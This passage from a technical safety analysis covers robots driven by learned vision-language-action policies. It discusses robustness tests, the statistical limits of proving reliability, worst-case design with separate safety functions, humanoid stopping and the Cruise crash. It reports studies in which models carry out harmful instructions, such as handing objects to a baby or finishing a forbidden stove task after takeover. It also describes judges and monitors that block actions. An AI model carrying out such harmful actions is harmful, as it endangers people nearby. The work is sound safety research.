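The size of a change in conditions does not reliably predict its effect. In *RoboCasa-Shift*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran the model GR00T N1.5 on four simulated kitchen tasks, with 20 starting situations for each. They repeated every run with one thing changed and everything else the same, including the random numbers the model uses, so they could measure both the overall success rate and how many of the 80 outcomes changed.

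| Change | Fall in success rate (percentage points) | Outcomes that changed, out of 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera turned by up to 2° | 0 | 8 |
| Camera turned by up to 6° | 18.8 | 27 |
| Camera turned by up to 10° | 13.8 | 25 |
| Light reduced to 40% | 2.5 | 18 |
| Strong blur | 73.8 | 59 |

Turning the camera by two degrees or less changed whether the arm succeeded in one run out of ten. Four runs went from success to failure and four from failure to success, so the overall success rate stayed the same. An analyst who saw only that rate would conclude that the change was harmless.

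A turn of up to 10 degrees also reduced performance slightly less than a turn of up to 6 degrees. The difference was only four runs, so it may be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that a policy that copes with a large change will cope with a smaller one. The study covers only one model because the two others Wang and colleagues tried completed just one and two of 40 unchanged runs and were too weak to test further.

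Two changes together can also reduce performance more than their separate effects suggest. Suppose dim light leaves a policy with 80% of its normal success rate and a moved camera leaves it with 60%. If the two effects were independent, both together would leave it with 0.8 × 0.6 = 48%. Fei and colleagues tested six changes in pairs on OpenVLA-OFT and found that success rates were consistently lower than this kind of calculation predicts.

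Testing every combination of changes quickly becomes impractical. Chen and colleagues used 22 changes at three strengths each, which makes 66 settings, and ran each model 200 times in each setting. The 22 changes form 231 pairs, each with nine combinations of strengths, so testing all the pairs would take about 416,000 runs per model. Testing groups of three would take another 8.3 million. Testing the pairs is feasible in simulation, but a real arm that needs a minute per run would take more than nine months of continuous work to test them.

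### Whether newer models do better

The drop is much smaller in newer models. On LIBERO-Plus, π0 scored 53.6% overall and the newer NEO-VLA scored 89.7%. Model size does not explain the improvement, because NEO-VLA has about two billion parameters, while the older OpenVLA has seven billion and scored 15.6%.

A model's training data seems to affect how well it handles altered scenes. Fan and colleagues trained one version of NEO-VLA on robot movements alone and another on movements mixed with ordinary questions about images and text. They tested both in randomly altered scenes in the simulator RoboTwin 2.0. The version trained on the mixed data succeeded in 69.4% of runs, and the version trained on movements alone succeeded in 10.7%.

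More varied demonstrations also help, though unevenly. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 extra demonstrations with changes like those in their tests. Its success rate with a moved camera rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, but with a changed starting pose it rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%. The camera gain partly reflects the fact that a moved camera was no longer a new condition for this model.

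The remaining drop looks smaller in success rates than in failure rates, which matter more for a hazard analysis. NEO-VLA's failure rate rises from 2.6% on the unchanged tasks to 10.3% on the variants. Another recent model, evaluated in *RoboSeed* (2026), failed in 65 of 2,000 standard runs and 2,003 of 10,030 changed ones, about six times as often.

New models also have different weaknesses from earlier ones. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) succeeds in 96.2% of runs when the starting pose is changed, a condition under which most earlier models failed, but in only 60.9% when the camera is moved. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), the model's success rate falls by less than two percentage points with changes in lighting, background or noise, but drops to 9.8% when the camera is moved. An integrator who switches to a better model therefore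 cannot reuse the old model's list of weaknesses.

Moved objects remain a problem for almost every model. On the LIBERO-PRO tests with changed positions, π0.5 succeeds in 20.8% of runs and NEO-VLA in 3.0%. Both score above 80% for layout on LIBERO-Plus, but that category also includes variants in which the researchers only added objects to the scene. Someone who read only the LIBERO-Plus table could easily conclude that NEO-VLA copes with moved objects.

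Models that perform similarly in unaltered scenes can still perform very differently in altered ones. In RoboTwin 2.0, the model FastWAM succeeds in 77.8% of runs in unaltered scenes and NEO-VLA in 75.8%. In the altered scenes, FastWAM drops to 1.9% and NEO-VLA to 69.4%. Fan and colleagues warn that the published results they compare come from different set-ups, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference.

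### What an analyst can list in advance

An analyst can list the kinds of change that might affect a policy. Chen and colleagues group such changes by where they enter the system: the camera images, the instruction, the readings of the arm's position, the motor commands, and the surroundings. These five groups would work well as prompts in a HAZOP. The analyst can also list the unsafe movements, as the drone study did.

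The analyst cannot list the changes from training conditions that will disrupt a particular policy, how large each must be to do so, or the combinations that are worse than the individual changes. These depend on what the network learned from its training data, such as the usual position of a bottle. Tests can reveal some of this, but only for the conditions tested and for that version of the policy.

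It is often easier to keep a condition from changing than to predict what the policy will do when it changes. Suppose the laboratory replaced the tube arm's detector and policy with one vision-language-action model. The integrator might then draw up this table:

| Change | How it could happen | Possible precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Camera points elsewhere | Technician wipes the lens | Check the position of a printed mark in the image before each run |
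| Tubes stand elsewhere | Technician puts the rack back 10 centimetres to the left | Fit pins so that the rack goes in only one place |
| Instruction has extra words | Technician adds "and mind the wet bench" | Offer a fixed menu of instructions |
| Commands arrive late | Another program slows the computer | Stop the arm when a command is overdue |
| Something else is in the slot | Technician leaves a pipette in the rack | Weigh each slot before the arm moves |

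The laboratory can take these precautions without knowing how the policy works because it controls its own bench. A drone operator cannot control the wind or the trees, but can measure the wind and ground the drone when the wind exceeds a set speed. Choosing that speed would take far more than 20 flights at each wind level.

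## How often a learned component will fail

A risk assessment needs a probability for each harm, and for a learned component, testing is one way to estimate it. In the drone study by Senczyszyn and colleagues, the drone got past a single tree in still air in all 20 test flights. But a drone that fails in one flight out of 20 on average would still have a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) of doing the same.

### The limit after a run of successes

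Let *p* be the probability that the component fails in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as *p* grows. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which such a run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

This value is the 95% upper limit on the failure rate. For large *n* it is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

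For the drone's 20 clean flights, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 14%, so the drone could still fail in as many as one flight in seven. At a wind speed of 4.5 metres per second, it failed once in 20 flights, and the same reasoning gives a limit of about 22%. Lowering the limit to one failure in 1,000 flights would take about 3,000 clean flights at each wind speed.

The tube detector may make at most one serious error in 10,000 reports. To show this, the integrator must test it on about 30,000 pictures for each condition on the list, such as tinted tubes in low sun, without a serious error. A detector that only just meets the requirement would make three serious errors on average and almost certainly fail the test. Even a detector ten times better would have a 26% chance of failing.

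### Failure rates per hour

Safety targets are often given as failures per hour. After *t* hours without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*t* per hour, so showing that a component meets its target takes a run without failures about three times as long as the target interval between failures.

| Target: at most one dangerous failure in | Failure-free hours needed | One robot running without pause | 1,000 robots |
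|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 hours | 30,000 | 3.4 years | 30 hours |
| 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 years | 125 days |
| 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 years | 34 years |
| 1 billion hours | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 340 years |

One failure in a million hours is the highest rate that performance level d allows for a safety function.

A robot with a high success rate can still make many mistakes. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, point out that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day will make 100 mistakes a day. Establishing a 99% success rate takes 300 movements without a mistake, or about 43 minutes of work for this robot. Establishing that it makes no more than one mistake a year would take three years of work without a mistake. Most mistakes injure nobody, so an integrator would set the strictest target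 only for the dangerous ones.

### Three assumptions behind the limit

The calculation assumes that the trials are independent, that the test conditions match those in use, and that the component stays the same.

Pictures taken in quick succession are often not independent trials. At 30 pictures per second, 30,000 pictures are less than 17 minutes of video. A detector that locates a tube in one picture will probably locate it in the next hundred as well. If the video shows only 40 tubes, the number of independent trials is closer to 40 than to 30,000, and the limit is closer to 7% than to 1 in 10,000.

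The limit applies only to the mix of situations in the test. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993) that they knew of no way to convert a program's test result from one environment into a prediction for another.

The assumption that the component is unchanged no longer holds once the supplier updates the model. Littlewood and Strigini warn that even in ordinary software, a bad repair can make a program less reliable by any amount, and that only a long period of operation without failures can restore confidence. The problem is worse for a learned policy, because retraining can change every weight.

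If a supplier updates the policy every month, a fleet of 1,000 robots collects about 730,000 hours with each version. That gives, at best, a limit of one failure in roughly 240,000 hours. More years of operation do not improve this limit, because each update restarts the count. The supplier would need more than 4,100 robots to reach a limit of one failure in a million hours before the next update.

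### The classical results

Aircraft engineers faced these numbers long before robots had learned policies. The usual requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA study by Butler and Finelli from the same period, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. On average, a tester would wait more than a million years to see the first failure with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

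Repairing each fault as it appears does not shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli examined an experimental program whose chance of failing on any one input had fallen from 98% to less than 0.1% over six stages of repair. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and the last alone would take about 340,000 years to appear.

Littlewood and Strigini found the same slowdown in tests of a command and control system. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Frequent faults show up early, leaving the rare ones. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

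Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but can process them quickly. If a system gets one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing could be enough. The tube detector partly fits this exception, since it could process 30,000 pictures in 50 minutes. But the tester also has to know whether each answer is right. If measuring each tube's true position takes a minute, checking all 30,000 pictures would take 500 hours.

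Despite these results, engineers may still be able to quantify the reliability of some software. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, deny that their earlier work set a fixed numerical limit. The reliability a team can show depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can quantify reliability in at least one meaningful case, and that those who merely follow a standard in such a case may miss chances to reduce risk. A test can realistically target one error in 10,000 reports, but not one failure in a billion hours.

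### Why hardware is easier

A maker of gripper springs can put 1,000 springs on a test rig. The metal differs slightly from spring to spring, and each spring wears at a different rate, so the maker gets 1,000 separate results. The maker can also make the springs fail sooner by loading them more heavily than any gripper would.

Neither approach works for the detector. A network normally repeats its errors on the same picture, so the supplier learns no more from 1,000 copies than from one unless the copies meet different situations. Software fails on particular combinations of inputs, so there is also no obvious equivalent of a heavier load. Littlewood and Strigini add that the usual failure rates for hardware cover wear and breakage but leave out design mistakes. A circuit as complex as the program it replaces could be just as hard to validate.

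Hardware engineers can also duplicate a part. If two springs each fail once in 1,000 years and fail independently, both will rarely fail at the same time. Running several versions of a program gives similar protection only if the versions also fail independently. Butler and Finelli calculate the effect for three versions that vote on each output, where each version runs once per second and fails once in a million runs. The chance of a system failure per hour is about one in 100 million if the versions fail independently, but could be as high as one in 100 if they do not.

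In an experiment that Butler and Finelli describe, Knight and Leveson tested whether 27 separately written versions of a program would fail independently. Across a million inputs, several versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that some inputs are difficult for every version. Two detectors from different suppliers could likewise both misplace a tinted tube in low sun, so the integrator can't multiply their error rates to estimate how often both will fail.

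### Evidence from before the test

The 3/*n* limit ignores what the team already knew. A Bayesian analysis expresses that knowledge as a probability and updates it with the test results. For a component that has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, Littlewood and Strigini give the probability that it will run for another *t* hours as

((*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*))^*a*,

where *a* and *b* describe the team's belief before the test. In the simple case where *a* = 1, *b* acts like a credit of failure-free hours. A team with no credit (*b* = 0) that sees 1,000 clean hours can expect another 1,000 with a probability of one half. To have even odds of a million clean hours after the same test, the team needs a credit of 999,000 hours. Almost all of its confidence would then come from what it believed before the test.

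A supplier's record could justify some confidence in its next detector, but not much. Suppose the supplier's last five detectors all met their targets and the team knows nothing else. Littlewood and Strigini's formula for *n* successes out of *n*, (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), gives the next detector a 6/7 probability of meeting its target. The formula assumes that the new detector is similar to the old ones, but nobody had a convincing measure of similarity for software, and a detector with a new network or new training data may have little in common with its predecessor.

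The team can also ask an expert. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, expect expert judgement to keep an important role, and look for a formal way to make cautious claims from it. Suppose an engineer is 99% sure that the detector makes at most one serious error in 10,000 reports. A very cautious team could assume that the detector is always wrong if the engineer is mistaken. The probability of an error is then at most

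0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 1 ≈ 0.01,

or one in 100. Nearly all of this comes from the 1% of doubt, so the team would gain more by reducing the doubt than by improving the detector.

### Simulating the rare cases

A team can reduce the number of trials by testing mostly in dangerous situations and then correcting for how rare they are. This is the idea behind rare-event simulation. Suppose a tinted tube in low sun accounts for one pick in 2,000. The team simulates 1,000 of these picks, and the arm grips the tube badly in 20 of them. This situation then adds

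1/2,000 × 20/1,000 = 1/100,000

to the rate of bad grips per pick. In an ordinary simulation, the team would need about two million picks to see the same 20 failures.

The result is only as accurate as the figure of one in 2,000, and it covers only situations that the team thought to simulate. Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that their drone analysis also assumes a faithful simulation, and that real flights may reveal dangers no simulation can capture. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini note that cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the test set-up works correctly and whether the program that judges the results can recognize a failure. For example, even a billion runs will not reveal failures caused by sun glare if the simulator never produces glare on the camera.

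### Evidence from driverless taxis

Large fleets can collect hours of real-world operation quickly, and robotaxis are the best example. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. That is over 13 million hours at an assumed average of 20 miles per hour. The company compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas.

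| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

The first row corresponds to about three crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Chance cannot explain a difference this large. With three crashes, the 95% upper limit on the crash rate is about 0.03 per million miles, or one seventh of the human rate.

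These are the company's own figures, but an independent study also found fewer crashes. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the insurer-funded American road safety institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles. The cars had 68% fewer police-reportable crashes and 81% fewer crashes with injuries. The difference in police-reportable crashes ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small.

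The record applies to the conditions in which the cars drove. Waymo's comparison leaves out motorways, and its cities have little snow. Analysts also note that the cars are restricted to urban roads the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026).

Waymo says even its fleet has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. Driving 271.3 million miles without a fatal crash would show only that the rate is below about 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The company has therefore simulated its software in reconstructions of real fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

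The figures also combine many versions of the software. Waymo explains that splitting the miles by version would weaken the statistics. To show that a new version has fewer serious crashes than human drivers, the fleet would have to drive 3 ÷ 0.21 ≈ 14 million miles without one, which would take weeks at millions of miles a week. Showing that the new version is at least as good as Waymo's average so far would take about 270 million miles without a serious crash, as many as the company has driven in total. Waymo therefore judges each new version by a separate safety process before release, and later checks that process against the crash record.

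### What this leaves for a new robot

Robot fleets are growing, but they are harder to learn from than fleets of driverless cars. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection that makers will ship around 82,000 humanoids in 2026, up from about 2,500 in 2024. If all of them ran the same policy without pause, they would collect three million hours of operation in less than two days. But they come from different makers, run different software and do different jobs. Somebody also has to record the failures. American rules require driverless car operators to report even minor crashes, but when a robot arm grips a tube badly without dropping it, there is no record unless the integrator has arranged to log it.

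The first robots of a new type have to start work before any fleet evidence exists. Littlewood and Strigini suggested in 2011 that some systems could start with a less strict requirement, as long as people treat this as a social and political decision about acceptable risk. Another option, described in their 1993 article, is to design the surroundings so that safety does not depend on extremely reliable software. Under British nuclear guidelines of the time, engineers were never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands. The tube detector also has a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, because the caps and goggles prevent most bad grips from injuring anyone.

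## Assuming the learned component may do anything

When nobody can show how rarely a policy fails, an analyst can assume that it always fails and may command any movement at any time, including the most dangerous one. Protection then has to come from separate safety functions that contain no learning. On the tube arm, these could be a speed limit, a zone the arm cannot enter, and the stop that the door switch triggers.

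### Why the policy's errors may not matter

These functions bypass the policy. A safety controller measures the position and speed of each joint and cuts power to the motors if either passes its limit, whatever the policy has commanded. The analyst then has to show two things:

- no command can take the arm outside the limits while the safety functions work;
- nothing the arm can do within the limits injures anyone.

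If both are true, an injury requires a failed safety function, and engineers can calculate how often those fail. The stop on the tube cell's door fails dangerously 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ times per hour. Even if the policy swung the arm at the technician every time the door opened, it could hit the technician only after such a failure, or about once in 280 years. Showing that the policy itself is this reliable would take more than 7 million hours of testing without a dangerous error. The supplier could also replace the policy every month without redoing the calculation, because it doesn't depend on the policy.

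Stopping takes time, so the protection also needs distance. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, give the standard formula for the gap between a protective sensor and the danger:

S = K × T + C.

K is the speed at which a person approaches, 2 metres per second for a reaching hand and 1.6 for someone walking. T is the time from detection until the machine stops, and C allows for how far a hand gets before the sensor detects it. For a door that lets nothing through until it opens, C is zero. If the tube arm takes 0.3 seconds to stop, it has to stay 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 metres behind the door, which takes up a lot of bench space. A lock that keeps the door shut until the arm has stopped would save that space.

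Suppose the integrator fits such a lock, and a reset button outside the cell without which the arm cannot restart. The hazards from the first list then look like this. (The broken glass is gone because the tubes are now plastic.)

| Hazard | Worst thing the policy could do | Protection | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving arm | Drive at full speed towards the doorway | Screen and locked door | Yes, if the screen withstands the blow |
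| Closing gripper | Close on a hand | No hand can be inside while the arm has power | Yes |
| Restart after a pause | Set off while the technician refills the rack | Reset button outside the cell | Yes |
| Chemical in the tube | Crush a tube, or hold it so that it falls as the door opens | Screen, spill tray, goggles | Partly |
| Two chemicals that react | Smash one tube into another | None, since fumes can drift round the screen | No |

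The chemical hazard is worse than its row in the table suggests. The fault tree for a splash at the open door put the chance of a bad grip causing a fall at 1 in 1,000. Assuming the worst possible policy, that chance is 1, and the cap gives no protection because the policy could also knock it off. The only protection left is the goggles, which the technician forgets one time in 20. With three shifts a day, that makes about 55 splashes a year instead of one every 37 years.

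The integrator can fix this without learning anything about the policy. The door lock could release only when the arm is at the far end of the bench, behind a low wall, with its power off. If the policy never parks the arm there, the door stays shut, which delays the work but injures nobody. The spill tray has to hold the contents of every tube in the cell, because the policy may have broken them all. If some chemicals react with each other, the integrator can ban them from the same run or fit an extraction hood.

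### Keeping AI out of safety functions

Some practitioners want this separation everywhere. *Why AI Should Never Be Responsible for Warehouse Safety*, in the workplace safety trade magazine EHS Today, accepts AI for planning a robot's route. But it argues that AI must not decide whether a 3,000-pound vehicle stops for a worker, because nobody fully understands how a learned system will behave in every situation. It says the stop should follow rules that engineers can verify and work even when the navigation software misreads the scene. Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* similarly argues for safety layers that do not depend on the AI being right.

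The EHS Today article also describes an accident that separation alone would not have prevented, because a robot can release a gas even when it moves slowly and keeps its distance from everyone. In 2018, a robot at a fulfilment centre in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. More than 50 workers needed treatment on site and 24 went to hospital. The robot did what its designers intended, but its safety system did not account for what the robot was carrying.

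The worst-case argument therefore works only under certain conditions:

- the robot's body, tools and load are harmless within the limits;
- a safe state exists, and the safety function can always bring the robot into it;
- harm depends on quantities that a simple sensor can measure, such as speed, force or distance.

A fixed arm behind a screen nearly meets these conditions, apart from its load, but many of the robots that now use learned policies do not come close.

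### Humanoids fall when the power goes off

For a fixed arm, the usual safe state is power off. Ding and colleagues at Siemens cite a company reference design in which two switches cut the power. Together, the switches fail dangerously about 1.5 times in a billion hours, and the whole emergency stop reaches level e.

A walking humanoid falls over if it loses power. According to EHS Today, such robots weigh up to 150 pounds (68 kilograms). If the centre of mass drops by 0.8 metres, the fall releases about 530 joules. A fixed arm with 10 kilograms of moving mass has about 0.3 joules of kinetic energy at the reduced speed of 250 millimetres per second.

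A humanoid's safe state is standing still, which it can do only while its balancing software works. An analyst who assumes that this software may do anything must assume it may let the robot fall. Ding and colleagues call this the fail-passive gap. They built a work cell for a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid, with a light curtain, an emergency stop and a safety controller. Established methods can give a failure rate for everything up to the point where the stop command leaves the controller, but not for what the robot does next. Stopping too abruptly can topple the robot, and if it has one foot in the air, it must put that foot down first.

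The researchers cut the robot's connection to the controller in four ways, three times each. The robot came to a stable stand within 1.3 seconds in all 12 runs. With so few runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is still 22%.

Their figure for the worst-case stopping time, about 1.1 seconds, also looks too low. It allows roughly 0.04 seconds for the wireless link, but the delay can reach 0.19 seconds before the system treats the signal as lost. With that delay, the total is about 1.3 seconds. Someone walking covers about 2 metres in that time, and the cell measures only 3 by 1.5 metres. The robot may also be walking towards the person.

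Whether a stop succeeds depends on what the robot is doing when the command arrives. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, trained a network to estimate the chance of success at each moment. They recorded the robot's states during a task, started simulations from many of them, and triggered a stop in each simulation. A stop counted as successful if the robot reached a stable stance without falling or hitting anything. They then collected more examples where the network predicted poorly, mostly near the boundary between success and failure. When the estimate drops below a set threshold, the robot stops early, while it can still do so safely.

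The researchers ran this monitor on a real G1. It could make stops more reliable, but it is itself learned and may predict a safe stop when the robot would fall. Ding and colleagues, some of whom worked on both studies, accept that the monitor does not provide a failure rate certifiers could use.

A fence that keeps people beyond falling distance of the robot would be simpler, because the analysis could then assume that the balancing software may do anything. But most of the interest in humanoids comes from the prospect of using them in places where people already work.

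### The Cruise crash

Stopping is not always the safest thing a driverless car can do. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped with her underneath.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses reports that Cruise commissioned to reconstruct what followed. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car moved off again to pull over. It dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 miles per hour. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. It stopped early only because its software registered a slipping wheel, and might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

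The pull-over was a safety measure meant to reach a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that makes a further crash less likely. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that the software chose whether to pull over or stay put based on the type of collision. It misclassified this one as a side impact, so it pulled over. The investigators Cruise hired found no hardware or software failure, and Koopman treats the case as a functional insufficiency.

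An analyst could have asked what the pull-over maneuver would do if the software misclassified a collision. Testing alone would probably not have led anyone to ask this, because such collisions are rare. Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would occur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its systems, and the updated version would have kept the car where it was. That would have been the right response in this case, but a car that always stays put can block a fire engine. Critics had already attacked Cruise for cars that stopped in traffic, and Koopman suspects that this pressure influenced the design. He recommends that after any collision the car wait briefly for remote staff, and that it not move until the system knows where everyone is, including anyone under the car.

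*Physical AI Safety*, an article by Gill-Lakhowal (2026), calls on industrial teams to define approved exit states for their robots in advance. For the tube arm, "stop and keep the gripper shut" would be enough in nearly every case. A car needs several exit states and a way to choose between them. If that choice depends on learned perception, the analyst can no longer ignore the learned component.

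### Harmless and harmful actions with the same movement

Sometimes no limit on movement can separate a safe action from a dangerous one. In *HazardArena*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) built pairs of tasks that need the same skill but differ in what the robot handles or where it puts it. For example, putting a power bank on a tray is harmless, but putting it on a cooker is a fire hazard. They trained four vision-language-action models on demonstrations of only the harmless versions, then gave the models instructions for both versions.

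As training made the models better at the harmless tasks, they also completed more of the harmful ones. The researchers repeated the test with the model π0 on a real arm, running 100 trials per condition and using safe substitutes such as a soft dummy for the baby.

| Task | Harmless version completed | Harmful version completed | Harmful version after refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand an object to a baby | 89% | 82% | 0% |
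| Insert an object into an outlet | 33% | 25% | 1% |
| Discard a cigarette | 37% | 33% | 0% |
| Mix cleaning products | 29% | 17% | 1% |
| Discard valuables | 42% | 41% | 0% |
| Average | 46.0% | 39.6% | 0.4% |

In simulation, π0 completed 33% of the harmful tasks but reached the point just before the harm in 61%. In many of the other runs it probably fumbled, so the low figures in the middle rows do not mean that the model recognized the danger.

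Refusal training added demonstrations in which the arm approaches the object and then returns to its starting position. This nearly eliminated the harmful actions and left performance on the harmless ones about the same. But the researchers generated these demonstrations from the benchmark's own scenarios, so the result is weak evidence about dangers that nobody listed. In simulation, most of the remaining failures came from pairs of scenarios that look or sound alike, such as handing different objects to a baby.

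They also tried a separate vision-language model as a judge that could block the robot's actions. It caught every electrical and fire hazard but none of the hazards to property, such as throwing away a wallet. It raised a false alarm in a third of the harmless fire scenarios.

An integrator can sometimes turn such a hazard into one that a simple function can handle. Power sockets stay in one place, so a forbidden zone can cover them. A baby moves around, but someone can lock the knives away. On the tube arm, putting a tube in the wrong slot takes the same movement as putting it in the right one, and the injury may happen hours later, when the technician uses the wrong chemical. A barcode reader at each slot would detect the mistake. These measures all require someone to have thought of the hazard first.

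### Teaching robot models to stop

A model that refuses to start a dangerous task may still finish one that is under way. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*. They let an ordinary model begin a forbidden task, then handed control to a model trained not to do it. Some of the trained models never turned on a stove when they controlled the arm from the start, but turned it on in every run when they took over halfway. Others dropped the bottle they were holding, which left their task unfinished.

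As a remedy, the researchers relabeled the demonstrations of the forbidden task so that the correct action at every step was to keep the arm still and leave the gripper as it was. They trained the model on these examples together with ordinary demonstrations of permitted tasks.

| After taking over a forbidden task | Original model | Trained to return home | Trained to hold still |
|---|---|---|---|
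| Completed the task | 99.7% | 11.6% | 1.3% |
| Dropped an object or caused another physical incident | 12.1% | 4.1% | 0% |

The model trained to hold still also succeeded in 96.9% of runs on permitted tasks in one group and 93.1% in the other. Liu and colleagues tested only one type of model, trained it once per task, and did not use a real robot. They also chose only tasks in which a scripted command to hold still already prevented harm.

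If a scripted hold works, an integrator can have a safety controller carry it out without any learning. The trained model can also recognize a forbidden task and stop without an outside signal. This is useful where no simple sensor can detect the danger, but the model would be a poor replacement for the tube arm's brakes and spring.

### The cost in speed and usefulness

An analyst who assumes the learned component may do anything must treat every robot as if it were as dangerous as its hardware allows. The safety functions must then restrict a good policy as much as a bad one.

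A moving arm's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed. An arm with 10 kilograms of moving mass has about 11 joules at 1.5 metres per second, 36 times as much as at 250 millimetres per second. But the slower arm takes six times as long to cover the same distance. *The Secret to Safer Automation?*, a guide from the robot maker Epson, describes the same trade-off between robots behind a barrier, which are fast but cannot interact with people, and robots with limited power and force, which can interact with people but are slow and less precise.

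The tube cell loses little, because the arm can run at full speed behind the screen and the technician opens the door only once a shift. A robot that hands parts to a colleague all day would lose much more. eWeek's *Nvidia’s New ‘Halos’ System Aims to Make Robots Safer Around Humans* points out that humanoids cannot avoid all contact, because their work includes lifting heavy things and passing objects to people. A force limit low enough to protect someone's face could leave such a robot too weak for its job.

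### When the sensor that finds people is learned

Restricting the robot only when someone is near can recover some speed. A light curtain can do this at a fixed boundary, but when a robot walks through a warehouse, its danger zone moves with it, and it has to tell people from shelves and pallets.

Tangermann (2026), in *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, reports that Agility Robotics' humanoid Digit 5 detects people with "proprietary AI algorithms" and then avoids them, stops or sits down. Sitting down is a sensible way to avoid falling, provided that the robot detects the person in time and keeps its balance on the way down. NVIDIA, which supplies the computer and safety software for Digit's human detection, disagrees with EHS Today and calls AI-driven safety "the key".

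With a learned detector, the analyst again needs an error rate that is hard to establish. Suppose a humanoid meets someone 25 times an hour and its detector misses one person in 10,000, or one every 400 hours. If every miss were dangerous and nothing else protected people, level d would allow at most one miss in 25 million encounters. Showing this would take 75 million varied encounters without a miss. *Open Questions in Physical AI Safety* points out that a safety filter acts on the perceived state of the world instead of the real one, so even a perfect stop would not help.

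A learned detector can still add protection if it can only restrict the robot's motion further. Suppose a conventional laser scanner always stops the robot when anything comes within its stopping distance, and a learned detector slows the robot earlier when it recognizes a person. If the detector misses someone, the scanner still stops the robot. That protection is lost if the robot may go faster, or ignore the scanner, whenever the detector reports that nobody is there. Ding and colleagues fitted their humanoid with an extra laser-based obstacle stop, whose reliability they had not established. They left it switched on but did not rely on it in the safety analysis.

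## Formal and probabilistic models of the robot

Locks, stops and reset buttons have to protect the technician in whatever order events happen. In the tube cell, the door might open before the power is off, or a colleague might press the reset button too early. If the integrator writes a machine-readable model of the cell, a computer can work through all such orders rather than the few a person can work through by hand.

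### Checking every state

Suppose the model contains four facts about the cell: whether the arm is parked behind its low wall, whether its power is on, whether the door is open, and whether the technician's hand is inside. Each has two possible values, so there are 2⁴ = 16 states. The integrator then writes down what can change the state:

- the arm can move only while its power is on;
- the hand can enter only through an open door;
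- the door can shut only when the hand is out.

The safety rule is that the hand must never be inside while the power is on. A program called a model checker searches every state reachable from the starting state for one that breaks the rule.

If the door unlocks as soon as the arm has parked, the checker finds a violation in three steps: the arm parks, the door opens, and the hand goes in with the power still on. The integrator makes the lock wait until the power is off. The checker then finds that a colleague can press the reset button while the hand is inside. Once the reset works only with the door shut, the cell can reach six of the 16 states, and none of them breaks the rule.

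That proof covers only the model. The model contains no tubes, so the checker could not have found a splash of acid.

### Two kinds of completeness

Huck therefore distinguishes two senses in which a hazard analysis can be complete. An analysis is complete with respect to the model if it finds every hazard the model contains. It is complete with respect to the real system if it finds every hazard that can occur in operation, which also requires the model to represent the robot and its surroundings accurately.

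An analyst also has to tell the checker which states are dangerous. According to Gleirscher's *Risk Structures* (2019), a risk model often labels only some states as safe or dangerous. The analyst can treat unlabelled states as safe until something shows otherwise, or as dangerous until someone clears them. Gleirscher follows the first, permissive approach because the stricter one can rule out too much.

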